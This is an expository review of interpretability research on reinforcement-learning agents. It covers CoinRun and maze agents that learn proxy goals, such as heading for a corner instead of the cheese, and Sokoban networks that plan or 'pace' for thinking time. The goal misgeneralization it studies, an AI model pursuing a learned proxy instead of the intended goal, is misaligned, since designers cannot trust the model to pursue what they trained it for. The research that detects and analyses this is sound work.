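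The CoinRun results also suggest that an agent may not have a single goal. In PPO, the actor is the part of the network that chooses actions, and the critic is the part that forecasts the return. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's forecasts on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable end wall, the forecast peaked just before the agent ran through the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so one training run produced two different proxies for the coin. The maze agents also have an actor and a critic, but the region experiment measured only where the mouse went.

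### Released weights and the number of runs

Langosco and colleagues published the code for their modified games and for training. Mini and colleagues obtained all fifteen maze networks already trained, so the networks themselves have also been shared. Their software, *procgen-tools*, loads the n = 5 agent from a single weight file labelled with its region size.

There appears to be one released network for each n, as Mini and colleagues describe one pretrained model per size. Langosco and colleagues say that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds, but not how many runs they made for each region size. Small differences within the family, such as one between the n = 6 and n = 7 agents, are therefore hard to interpret. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* later reported that the seed alone can change which goal an agent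 learns, with some outliers as rare as 1 in 500. The overall trend is more trustworthy, because random variation across fifteen separately trained agents would have to roughly follow region size to produce it.

The paper describes no checkpoints saved partway through training. The fifteen agents can therefore show how the learned goal varies with the cheese region after 200 million steps, but not when any of them began to favour the corner, or whether the n = 15 agent sought the corner before it learned to follow the cheese. Answering those questions would require training the agents again and saving checkpoints along the way.

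## 2023: Tests for learned goals inside the maze agents

The 2022 experiment measured how often each of the fifteen maze agents reached the cheese. It could not show why the same agent goes to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in another, or whether anything inside the network corresponds to either goal. Mini and colleagues investigated both questions in the n = 5 agent, which had trained with cheese only in the top-right 5×5 squares. They then ran a short version of their behavioural test on the other agents.

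### Predicting the choice at the decision square

The team ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs that had a decision square and cheese outside the old 5×5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be correct that often. If features of the maze allowed a better prediction, the mouse's choice would depend on the situation rather than being purely random.

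They tried eleven features. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese and the decision square, measured either in a straight line or in steps along the path. The other was how far the cheese lay from the bottom-left corner of the game grid. The team used logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

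A negative weight b means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that feature is larger.

Six features beat 71.4 per cent on their own, and each measures the distance from the cheese to the decision square, the top-right square or the top-right 5×5 region. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 region, at 77.5 per cent. Distances from the decision square to the corner did no better than always predicting "cheese".

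A regression on all six features reached 84.1 per cent, but its weights are hard to interpret because the features overlap so much. Statisticians measure overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features account for. A value above 4 is a warning sign. For the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the 5×5 region, the value was about 108, which means that the other features accounted for 99 per cent of their variation. The regression can then move weight from one feature to another, or even reverse a sign, with hardly any loss of accuracy. To find the dependable features, the team repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the features. Three features kept the same sign throughout:

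| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

A regression on the three distances predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes. Always predicting "cheese" is correct in 71.4 per cent, so the regression makes nearly two fifths fewer errors. No forecast could always be right, because the mouse's moves are partly random.

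Mini and colleagues must have rescaled the distances, probably to standard deviations, because a weight of −1.405 per square would make the predicted chance of reaching the cheese almost zero in any large maze. If so, the predicted chance is about 80 per cent in an average maze (the intercept b₀ is 1.355) and falls to 49 per cent if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. The team warns against relying on the sizes of the weights and trusts their signs more.

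### Which distances affect the choice

A regression can only show that distances and choices are correlated, so the team also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move at the decision square, so the effect can't just come from longer paths giving the mouse more chances to go wrong.

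There is less evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters separately. Dropping it lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the main data and did not lower it in a second batch of 10,000 runs, and the team found it hard to edit mazes in a way that changed only this distance. They still suspect that it has an effect. If it does, the mouse responds to cheese that looks close in the picture even when the path is long, which is why the researchers call its cheese-seeking "perceptually activated". For an agent that maximised discounted reward, normally only the number of steps would matter, and only slightly, because the discount in training was so small.

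The distance between cheese and corner is the strongest predictor, but it is confounded with maze size. Only a large maze has room for cheese far from the corner, and the team did not include maze size among its eleven features. Part of the distance's weight may therefore reflect how much harder large mazes are. The team reports that changing this distance by hand also changed how often the mouse took the cheese, but did not measure the effect across many mazes.

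### Several goals or one complicated goal

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that context determines which one it pursues. The same behaviour could come from one complicated goal, such as valuing cheese less the farther it is from the corner. The team considered such explanations and doubted that a simple one would fit, but did not test them. Their regressions also cover only one decision per maze, so they cannot show whether the agent's priorities change as it moves.

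To look for such changes, the team mapped the agent's preferred move at every square. In one maze, a mouse placed three squares above the cheese still heads for the corner. In others, the mouse stops short of the corner, and occasionally it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The researchers had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than these two. If a goal is defined as whatever predicts the agent's choices, "cheese and corner" is a good approximation for this agent but leaves some of its behaviour unexplained.

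Before publishing, the team posted a list of questions and invited readers to assign probabilities to possible answers. One question was whether the network had a single objective that it plans over, several context-dependent goals, or something stranger. Four readers gave the single objective a probability of between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and three of them thought "something stranger" was most likely. The results support their doubts about a single objective, but the experiments don't distinguish several goals from "something stranger", which nobody had defined.

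The readers' predictions about distances were easier to check. One reader gave a 90 per cent chance that the mouse would take the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the corner in a straight line, and a 92 per cent chance that closeness along the path would have the same effect. Only the straight-line distance to the corner kept a stable sign in the regressions. Another reader expected straight-line distance from the cheese to matter and path distance not to, but the evidence for path distance was stronger.

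### Channels that track the cheese

The team then looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Each grid, called a channel, is roughly a shrunken map of the screen. When the researchers moved the cheese, the pattern in eleven of the channels moved with it. Channel 55, for instance, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative values elsewhere.

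They tested these channels by resampling, which meant running the network on one maze but replacing the values in the eleven channels with values from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

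Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The gap is good evidence that the channels influence the choice mainly through the position of the cheese. Even a perfect cheese signal would not change the action every time, because the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one, or so far from the corner that the mouse ignores it. But the changes when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the channels also carry something else that affects the choice.

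A stricter version of the test gave weaker results. Causal scrubbing is a method for checking a claim about what part of a network computes: researchers randomise everything that the claim treats as irrelevant and see whether the output stays the same. The team applied it to 30 mazes and measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square, with eleven randomly chosen channels as a control:

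| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese-tracking channels depended only on the cheese, the change with cheese in the same place would be close to zero. It is 0.88 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the change with cheese in a random place and more than the change from replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if their claim were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions, which would raise the figures for both cheese placements.

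The average may also obscure the effect at the squares that matter. In a corridor, the mouse has only one sensible way to go wherever the cheese is, so most squares add little to the difference between the two conditions. The cheese's position matters most at forks, and the difference was much larger there in the test on decision squares. Together, the two tests support the modest claim that these channels carry the position of the cheese, that the agent uses it to choose its moves, and that the channels also carry other information.

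### Redirecting the mouse

If the agent uses these channels to locate the cheese, editing them should send it somewhere else. The researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a chosen square of the maze, then let the rest of the network run. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The researchers had tuned the value by hand on a single maze, but it worked on others too. It did not work everywhere, and the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

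To measure how well they could redirect the mouse, they removed the cheese and calculated how strongly the agent favoured the direct path to each square. If that path takes t moves, with probabilities π₁ to πₜ, the score is their geometric mean:

score = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Taking the root prevents distant squares from scoring low just because they need more moves. In 13×13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the team didn't find.

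The edit worked best near the route to the corner. The score was about 0.9 for squares on that route and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away from it. Some of this decline also occurs without the edit, because the agent already favours the route to the corner. But the edit raised the score at every distance, so the signal in these channels has some effect throughout the maze, even where the agent usually still heads for the corner.

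One reader of the team's first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, since it might only record where the cheese is, and changing that record would redirect any agent seeking cheese. The team replied that a motivation inside a network has to consist of simple parts like this one, and that the various cheese channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The edit fits both views. It shows that the agent uses the recorded position to choose its moves, but it doesn't locate what makes the agent go towards the cheese instead of away from it.

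The team also changed the whole layer at once. They recorded its activations A with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector:

V = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted V from the activations at every step of the mouse's journey. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The activations are different at other squares, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to have a sensible effect there. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting V substantially lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding V had no effect.

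Subtracting the vector seems to hide the cheese from the agent. In many mazes the agent then behaved as if there were no cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which suggests that the vector depends on where the cheese is and not on the walls. This would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network has already registered the cheese.

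The team computed a similar vector for the corner from a pair of mazes, one of which had an open path to the extreme top right. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the network seems to handle the two attractions at least partly separately. The team never found a way to switch off corner-seeking as it had switched off cheese-seeking.

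### Direction signals near the output

These experiments suggest that the agent detects the cheese but goes wrong later in the network, where positions are turned into moves. Channel 55 follows the cheese well outside the 5×5 region where it lay in training, yet the mouse still often goes to the corner.

A student project examined the last convolutional layer of the same n = 5 network. It compared mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese began with a move up in one maze and a move right in the other. Several channels responded very differently to the two mazes. High values in channel 121 were associated with moving up, and high values in channel 73 with moving right.

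The author then put the mouse on the decision square of 25×25 mazes and selected the cases where channel 73 was high. When the cheese was in its training region, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of these cases, and the cheese was in that direction every time it did. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98 per cent of cases, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33 per cent. In the other 65 per cent, going right led to the corner. The later layers responded to the channel in the same way in both sets of mazes, but the channel no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

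To check that such a channel affects behaviour, the author put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 smaller mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 per cent of the mazes, up from 40 per cent. The channel evidently pushes the mouse upwards. But moving up is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom, so the experiment doesn't show that removing the channel would correct the agent's goal in general. The information is also spread over many channels. In one test maze, the author zeroed sixteen of the most important ones, and the mouse still went to the cheese.

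The project's author guessed that the agent learned to go to the corner first and to seek cheese later, and that training stopped before the old habit disappeared. Nobody can test this guess on the existing network without checkpoints from its training run.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied one of the pretrained maze networks using other techniques, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's output. They also designed small mazes to separate possible explanations of the agent's behaviour. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with more than 80 per cent probability. That could be a habit of moving up or a pull towards the corner, so they built a maze in which a step left led closer to the goal than a step up. The agent went left with 96 per cent probability.

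Trim and Grayston also considered whether the corner might be a stopping point on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse that starts in the corner should head for the cheese. In their test, it moved down with a probability of about 51 per cent and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10 per cent. This counts against the idea, but they tested only one maze, and the agent may never have encountered a position like that in training. They also studied only one network, so their results don't show whether agents with other cheese regions behave differently.

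### The same regression in thirteen agents

Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression for every region size from 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each agent. They left out n = 1 and n = 2, which ignored cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares and so gave the regression nothing to predict. These are the weights for the other thirteen agents:

| n | Straight line from decision square to cheese | Steps from decision square to cheese | Straight line from corner to cheese |
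|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000 | −0.681 | −1.935 |
| 4 | −0.476 | −0.276 | −1.438 |
| 5 | −0.745 | −0.348 | −1.278 |
| 6 | −0.324 | −1.606 | −1.361 |
| 7 | −0.208 | −1.087 | −1.670 |
| 8 | −0.606 | −0.759 | −1.833 |
| 9 | −0.112 | −0.933 | −1.943 |
| 10 | −0.040 | −1.051 | −2.075 |
| 11 | 0.000 | −1.102 | −1.212 |
| 12 | 0.000 | −0.860 | −1.732 |
| 13 | −0.045 | −1.002 | −2.286 |
| 14 | 0.150 | −0.743 | −1.394 |
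| 15 | −0.402 | −0.663 | −1.726 |

The weights for the distance between corner and cheese and for steps from the decision square are negative for all thirteen agents, so every agent is more likely to miss cheese that is far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. If each sign were a coin toss, the chance of thirteen negatives for a given feature would be 1 in 8,192. The weight for straight-line distance from the decision square, already the most doubtful of the three features, is less consistent. It is negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one.

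The weights in the last column do not shrink towards zero as n grows, although a wider cheese region would be expected to weaken the pull of the corner. The correlation between n and the size of the weight is only about 0.19 (calculated from the table), and it is positive, so the weights are slightly larger at larger n. With thirteen agents, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The smallest weight in the column belongs to n = 11 and the largest to n = 13, so agents with nearly the same training region can differ as much as any two in the family.

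This is compatible with the 2022 finding that agents with larger regions reach the cheese more often, because the weights describe how an agent's success varies from maze to maze. One agent could reach the cheese much more often than another and still fail mostly when the cheese is far from the corner. An agent's overall success would appear mainly in the intercept b₀, but Mini and colleagues report neither intercepts nor success rates for these thirteen agents.

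A negative weight in the last column also does not prove that an agent is drawn to the corner, because cheese far from the corner is more likely to be outside the agent's training region and more likely to be in a large maze. If the n = 15 agent always found cheese in familiar positions but sometimes got lost elsewhere, its weight would be negative even if the corner did not attract it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record where the mouse went when it missed the cheese, and compare familiar with unfamiliar cheese positions in mazes of the same size.

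The team fitted the same regression to the n = 5 agent twice, on different numbers of mazes, which gives an idea of how noisy the weights are. With 5,239 mazes, the weights for the two distances from the decision square were −0.577 for steps and −0.516 for the straight line. With about 550 mazes, they were −0.348 and −0.745, so the straight line now had the larger effect. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so the regression can estimate their joint effect fairly well but cannot reliably divide it between them. The distance between cheese and corner is only weakly correlated with either of them, so its weight, which changed from −1.405 to −1.278, is more trustworthy.

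The estimates for agents that rarely miss the cheese probably rest on very few failures. If the n = 15 agent missed it in 5 per cent of its mazes, for example, the regression would include only about 27 misses. Each region size also has only one agent, so differences between rows may be due to the seeds. The table is therefore good evidence for what the agents have in common, but not for how they differ.

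### The missing comparison of internals

One reader objected that these results might depend on an artificial training set. The reader predicted that a slightly different one, such as a set with a second cheese region at the bottom right or with cheese on 25 fixed squares scattered over the maze, would produce an agent that simply goes to the cheese. That agent would hardly ever miss, so there would be few failures for the distances in the regression to predict.

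The team disagreed that small changes would be enough. They noted that even the n = 15 agent sometimes goes to the top right instead of the cheese, although in many of its mazes the cheese could be anywhere. But they accepted that scattered squares might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker. The 2022 CoinRun result also supports the objection, since randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

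The scattered squares would also separate the number of cheese positions from their tie to one corner, which the existing family does not do. As n grows, the number of possible cheese positions and their average distance from the corner both rise, but the region always includes the corner, so going up and right remains a useful first move in most mazes. An agent trained on 25 scattered squares would have as many cheese positions as the n = 5 agent in a large maze, without the tie to one corner. If it sought cheese everywhere, that tie would explain the n = 5 agent's behaviour better than the small number of positions.

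The same reader wondered whether the network was too weak to learn a proper search for the cheese. The reader offered even odds that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would reach the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time. The team doubted that the network was too weak, because one with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned to get the cheese reliably in training. They expected a DreamerV3 agent to keep missing some of the cheese but would have been only somewhat surprised by a score above 90 per cent. Neither side appears to have run the experiment.

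Another suggestion in the same discussion was to compare the internals of a small-n agent, which misgeneralizes, with those of large-n agents, and to check whether the way the network works changes abruptly at some point. The team had already reported, without giving measurements, that the cheese vector had qualitatively similar effects in agents from n = 2 to n = 15 and that cheese attracted all of them locally. This is slightly surprising for n = 2, but that agent may respond to cheese only when it is near the corner.

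No published study appears to have made the full comparison. Researchers could begin with the existing trained networks, looking for cheese-tracking channels in each and repeating the resampling test on the same mazes. They would have to search each network separately, because channel 55 need not play the same role in all of them. The most promising place to look for an abrupt change is between n = 2 and n = 3, where real conflicts between cheese and corner first appear in the training mazes and the agents begin to pursue cheese outside the top-right region. With only one network on each side of that boundary, a sharp difference could be due to the random seeds, so researchers would need to train several more agents at both sizes.

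## 2024: A planning effect tracked through two billion training steps

Changes during training are easier to date in the Sokoban agents than in the maze agents, because FAR AI, a research organisation in California, trained new copies of the Sokoban agents and saved checkpoints along the way. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used the checkpoints to measure how much an agent gained from thinking steps at successive points in its training. (The study by Taufeeque and colleagues is an expanded version of the same work.)

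### The replication and its released checkpoints

The team followed the 2019 recipe closely and trained three kinds of network on the 900,000 unfiltered levels: DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and a ResNet. Each update used 20 steps from each of 256 copies of the game, or 5,120 steps in total. A full run took 391,200 updates and 2,002,944,000 steps, which exceeded the planned two billion because of a rounding error.

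DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, DRC(1,1) has 0.99 million and the ResNet has 3.07 million. These counts are far below those in the 2019 paper, but its authors told the team that the architectures were of comparable size and that some of the published numbers were typographical errors. The ResNet is therefore about 2.4 times as large as DRC(3,3), rather than 26 times as the 2019 figures implied. The difference between the two DRCs is nearly the same in both papers, at 297,600 parameters here and about 290,000 in the original.

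The team trained each architecture with five seeds. The learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the 2019 curves, but the curve for DRC(1,1) was not, and the new runs were less stable than the originals. At the end of training, the DRC(3,3) run chosen for the main analysis solved 99.3 per cent of unfiltered test levels and 42.8 per cent of hard ones. The chosen ResNet run solved 97.9 per cent of the unfiltered levels and 26.2 per cent of the hard ones.

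All fifteen runs are public. FAR AI uploaded them to its online repository, *learned-planner* (2024), on 15 July 2024 under the label "Upload all the checkpoints". The model card, *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), names one best checkpoint per architecture, each from the last step of its run. It also links to a file of training settings for every checkpoint, but doesn't list the steps at which the team saved them. The paper gives results at 100 million, 500 million, one billion and two billion steps, and plots curves at finer intervals. Dating an onset closely would require first checking the spacing of the saved checkpoints.

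### What thinking steps do for the finished network

The team gave DRC(3,3) between 0 and 16 thinking steps on all 50,000 medium validation levels. The success rate rose from 76.6 per cent with no thinking steps to 81.3 per cent with six, and more steps did not raise it further. This increase of 4.7 percentage points is close to the 4.5 points the team attributes to the original agent.

Behind the net gain are changes in both directions:

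| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking | 6.87% |
| Solved only without thinking | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.50% |

With thinking, the network solved 29 per cent of the levels it would otherwise have failed and failed 3 per cent of those it would otherwise have solved.

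Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that the network sometimes acts too soon, pushing the most convenient box straight away and blocking another. In one example that fits this well, the agent without thinking steps first pushed a box one square to the right, and by the time it went back for another, a third could no longer reach its target. With thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that worked.

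The timing of the pushes also supports the idea. On levels that the network solved only with extra thinking steps, those steps delayed the first three boxes and brought the fourth forward. The delay is better evidence than the result for the fourth box, which is hard to interpret because an agent that fails a level never has all four boxes in place at once. Across all levels, boxes reached their targets sooner with more thinking, so the extra steps don't simply make the network slower and more careful everywhere.

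Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions, which the team found with A\*, a standard search algorithm. The number of positions that A\* had to examine was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps needed. The team guesses that the network uses different rules of thumb from the ones they gave A\*.

### The effect over the course of training

At each checkpoint t, the planning effect is the difference between two success rates on the same levels:

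E(t) = S₈(t) − S₀(t)

S₈ is the share of levels that the checkpoint solves after eight thinking steps, and S₀ is the share that it solves with none.

DRC(3,3) acquired a strong planning effect within the first 70 million steps, about 3.5 per cent of the run. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that the effect then kept growing on hard levels and slowly weakened on medium ones. At 100 million steps, the network still failed more than half of the medium levels without thinking steps. Its success rate on them rose by another 29 percentage points over the rest of training, so most of its improvement came after it had learned to use extra time.

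The onset at 70 million steps is an estimate read from a curve, and the team did not define a threshold for it. The curve appears to cover only the run chosen for the main analysis. FAR AI has released four other DRC(3,3) runs, so researchers could measure how much the onset varies between seeds without training new agents.

Sampling error matters more for the hard levels than for the medium ones because there are only about 3,400 hard levels. If thinking changes the outcome on a similar share of levels in both sets, the margin of error for the planning effect at one checkpoint is roughly 0.3 points on the medium set and 1 point on the hard set. A gradual rise of a point or so on hard levels would be hard to tell from a flat line. The early rise on medium levels is much less likely to be sampling error.

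The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a further complication because it fell linearly over the run to a hundredth of its starting value. It was still at 97 per cent of that value at 70 million steps but had halved by a billion. The late weakening on medium levels therefore happened while the updates were shrinking, and a run with a different schedule might show it at another time or not at all.

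DRC(1,1) showed a similar planning effect. The team measured it by subtracting the score with no thinking steps from the best score at any number of steps tested. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the difference, so the size of this effect can't be compared directly with that for DRC(3,3). Extra steps also did less to extend what DRC(1,1) could solve. The levels that DRC(3,3) first solved after many thinking steps had longer solutions on average than those it solved after few, but for DRC(1,1) the average length stayed about the same.

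The team found little sign that the DRC's ability to use extra time gave it a particular advantage on difficult levels. When they plotted checkpoints by their scores on unfiltered and harder levels, the DRC and the ResNet lay on almost the same curve. The ResNet after a billion steps and DRC(3,3) after 100 million both solved 95.4 per cent of unfiltered levels, and they solved 50.0 and 47.9 per cent of medium levels respectively. The match was less close later in training. At checkpoints where each network solved 97.9 per cent of unfiltered levels, the DRC solved 66.6 per cent of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4 per cent. The unfiltered test set has only 1,000 levels, so networks with equal scores on it could still differ in skill by about a percentage point.

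### Why the effect might shrink on medium levels

The weaker effect on medium levels could mean that the network plans less. Late in training, it may have learned enough good rules of thumb to play these levels without planning, and a network that relies on fixed rules gains little from extra time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues came close to this interpretation when they wrote that training discourages the effect on comparatively easy levels.

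But the effect would also shrink if the network used extra time exactly as well as before and simply had fewer failures left to correct. Let r be the share of failed levels that thinking rescues and h the share of solved levels that it spoils. Then

E = r(1 − S₀) − hS₀

As S₀ rises, there are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to spoil, so E falls even if r and h stay the same. The table below applies the finished network's r and h (29.4 and 2.9 per cent, measured with six thinking steps) to the success rates the team reported for different points in training.

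| Training steps | Medium levels solved without thinking | Planning effect if r and h never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 47.9% | 13.9 points |
| 500 million | 66.6% | 7.9 points |
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 6.7 points |
| 2 billion | 76.6% | 4.6 points |

On these assumptions, the effect would fall by two thirds between 100 million and two billion steps even if the network kept using its time in the same way. A slow decline on medium levels is therefore poor evidence that planning has been lost. If the real curve falls less steeply than the last column, the network must have become better at rescuing levels or less likely to spoil them. The predicted decline differs slightly from a strict ceiling effect, since the finished network still fails nearly a quarter of medium levels.

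By the same formula, growth in the effect is more informative on hard levels. The network's success rate there also rises during training, so the effect would shrink if r and h stayed constant. If the effect really grows, thinking must be rescuing a larger share of failures or doing less damage than before, which would be evidence against a general loss of planning.

A network could also do more of its planning during ordinary steps. A well-trained DRC(3,3) may need only the nine layer updates before its first move to finish planning that took an earlier checkpoint several thinking steps. The ResNet shows that a network can work out a long plan in one pass. A probe on its activations predicted the direction of future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. Even 50 steps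 before a move, the probe was right about 80 per cent of the time. But the ResNet cannot have a planning effect, because it has no memory and computes the same answer each time it sees the same board.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a mixture of these explanations. They speculated that the network comes to find medium levels easier and also learns to make time for itself, by walking about before it commits to a push. The explanations predict different changes in measurements that researchers could take at every checkpoint:

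| What happens late in training | Share of failures that thinking rescues | Accuracy of the plan at the first move | Walking in circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network plans less | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Fewer failures are left to correct | Steady | Steady or rising | No particular change |
| Ordinary steps complete the plan sooner | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| The network makes its own thinking time | Falls | No particular change | Rises |

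Rescue rates are hard to compare across checkpoints, because the levels that a late checkpoint fails are harder on average than those that an early one fails. Researchers would have to follow a fixed group of levels or compare levels with solutions of similar length. They would also have to train new probes for each checkpoint, since the network may change how it stores a plan. Bush and colleagues probed checkpoints only up to 50 million steps, which is too early to explain a later decline.

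### Pacing

The idea that the network makes its own thinking time comes from watching it play. On one medium level, the agent walked up and down several times without touching a box, which the team called "pacing", and then played a correct solution. When the team gave it six thinking steps, it went directly to the first box and played the same solution.

Each step of pacing loses the agent 0.1 points, and because the team trained with a discount factor of 0.97, the delay also reduces the value of later rewards. From the start of a level, the 10-point bonus for finishing is worth 4.0 points if it comes after 30 steps and 3.3 if the agent first spends six steps pacing. A habit of pacing on every level would therefore lose a good deal of reward. Pacing can increase total reward only where the extra computation makes success much more likely or saves steps later.

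If the agent paces to gain time to think, it should pace mostly before it has a plan, and less when it is given extra time to think. Both predictions held on the medium levels. Most cycles, in which the game returns to an earlier position, began within the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of the level removed about 75 per cent of these early cycles. The figure for DRC(1,1) was about 60 per cent, which the team took as a sign that more of its cycles are accidental.

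The team then looked at cycles anywhere in a level. They collected 13,702 and replaced each one with the same number of thinking steps, so that an agent about to walk in a circle for N steps stood still and computed for N steps instead. In 86.74 per cent of cases, it did not start another cycle immediately afterwards. In 82.39 per cent, it did not start one at any time in the following N steps. (The second figure is sometimes easy to misread as the share of cycles that thinking removes. The substitution removes every original cycle by design, and the figure describes whether a new one takes its place.)

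On at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent also passed through the same positions after the substitution as it had after the original cycle, for at least 30 steps (about the length of a typical solution). In those cases, the walking had affected later play only by giving the agent time to compute.

The plan also improves while the agent paces. The F1 score of the probe for future box pushes rose by an average of 1.40 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 at comparable times on levels where the agent was not in a cycle. The difference is well outside the margin of error, but part of it may come from the choice of levels. The agent probably paces where its plan starts out poor and so has more room to improve.

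It is harder to establish whether the agent paces in order to think. The team suggested that it deliberately uses more computation. But when they trained a probe to detect whether the agent was currently in a cycle, it reached an F1 score of only 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for a probe that always answers yes. They concluded that the network does not seem to represent that it is pacing.

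Indecision could produce much the same behaviour. The team built a level with one box and two equally good routes to it. The agent went three steps right, came back, and then went left, although it had nothing to gain from more planning because either route would do. An agent whose plan keeps changing will often double back, and thinking steps will reduce this by letting the plan settle before the agent moves. The extra computation would still help such an agent, but training may not have reinforced the walking for that reason.

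Counting cycles at successive checkpoints would help show whether the agent paces to gain thinking time or because it is indecisive. An untrained agent wanders at random, so the count should start high and fall as the agent becomes competent. A steady decline would fit indecision better. If the count later rose, and the rise was concentrated on levels where thinking steps had helped earlier checkpoints, that would suggest training had rewarded pacing for the time it provides.

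### Whether the plan guides the agent's moves

To test whether the network uses its plan, the team intervened on the activations with a box-directions probe for the pushes and an agent-directions probe for the player's own route. Interventions with the box-directions probe influenced behaviour significantly more.

The team built simple levels to find out why. In the level with two equally good routes, they used the agent-directions probe to write in one route at the first step. The agent followed whichever route they chose and no longer turned back. But when the agent had several possible paths, this probe had much less influence, and the box-directions probe steered the agent more effectively. The team inferred that the network relies primarily on the planned box movements and secondarily on the agent's planned route. This makes sense in Sokoban, where the route matters mainly because it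 gets the agent to the correct side of a box.

One experiment used the box-directions probe to impose a roundabout path for the first four steps in an almost empty level. The agent followed that path, then computed and took a shorter one as soon as the intervention stopped. The stored plan evidently controls the next push, but the network keeps revising it during play. A single edit may therefore fail to change later moves even when it targets the right representation.

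These experiments are good evidence that the finished network acts on its plan, but they don't show when in training it began to do so. A checkpoint at 70 million steps might contain a plan that a probe can read but that has little effect on the rest of the network. Finding when the plan began to affect behavior would require the same interventions on early checkpoints.

The team also used probes to look for values attached to candidate plans, but found none. A probe with access to the whole board accounted for 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the network's forecast of its return, depending on the layer. Probes restricted to single squares accounted for 41.0 to 79.2 per cent, and the team could not see different plans in their readings. They think the whole-board probe was probably counting the squares the agent would step on. Since every step carries the same penalty, that count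 almost determines the return.

### Path channels in the trained DRC(3,3)

The 2024 results also suggested that the plan might be simpler to find than the probes had indicated. The team trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that try to break activations into separate, interpretable features. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel of the DRC. For the agent's next moves, single channels scored an average of 5.9 F1 points higher than the autoencoder features, and probes that combined all the channels did about as well as single channels.

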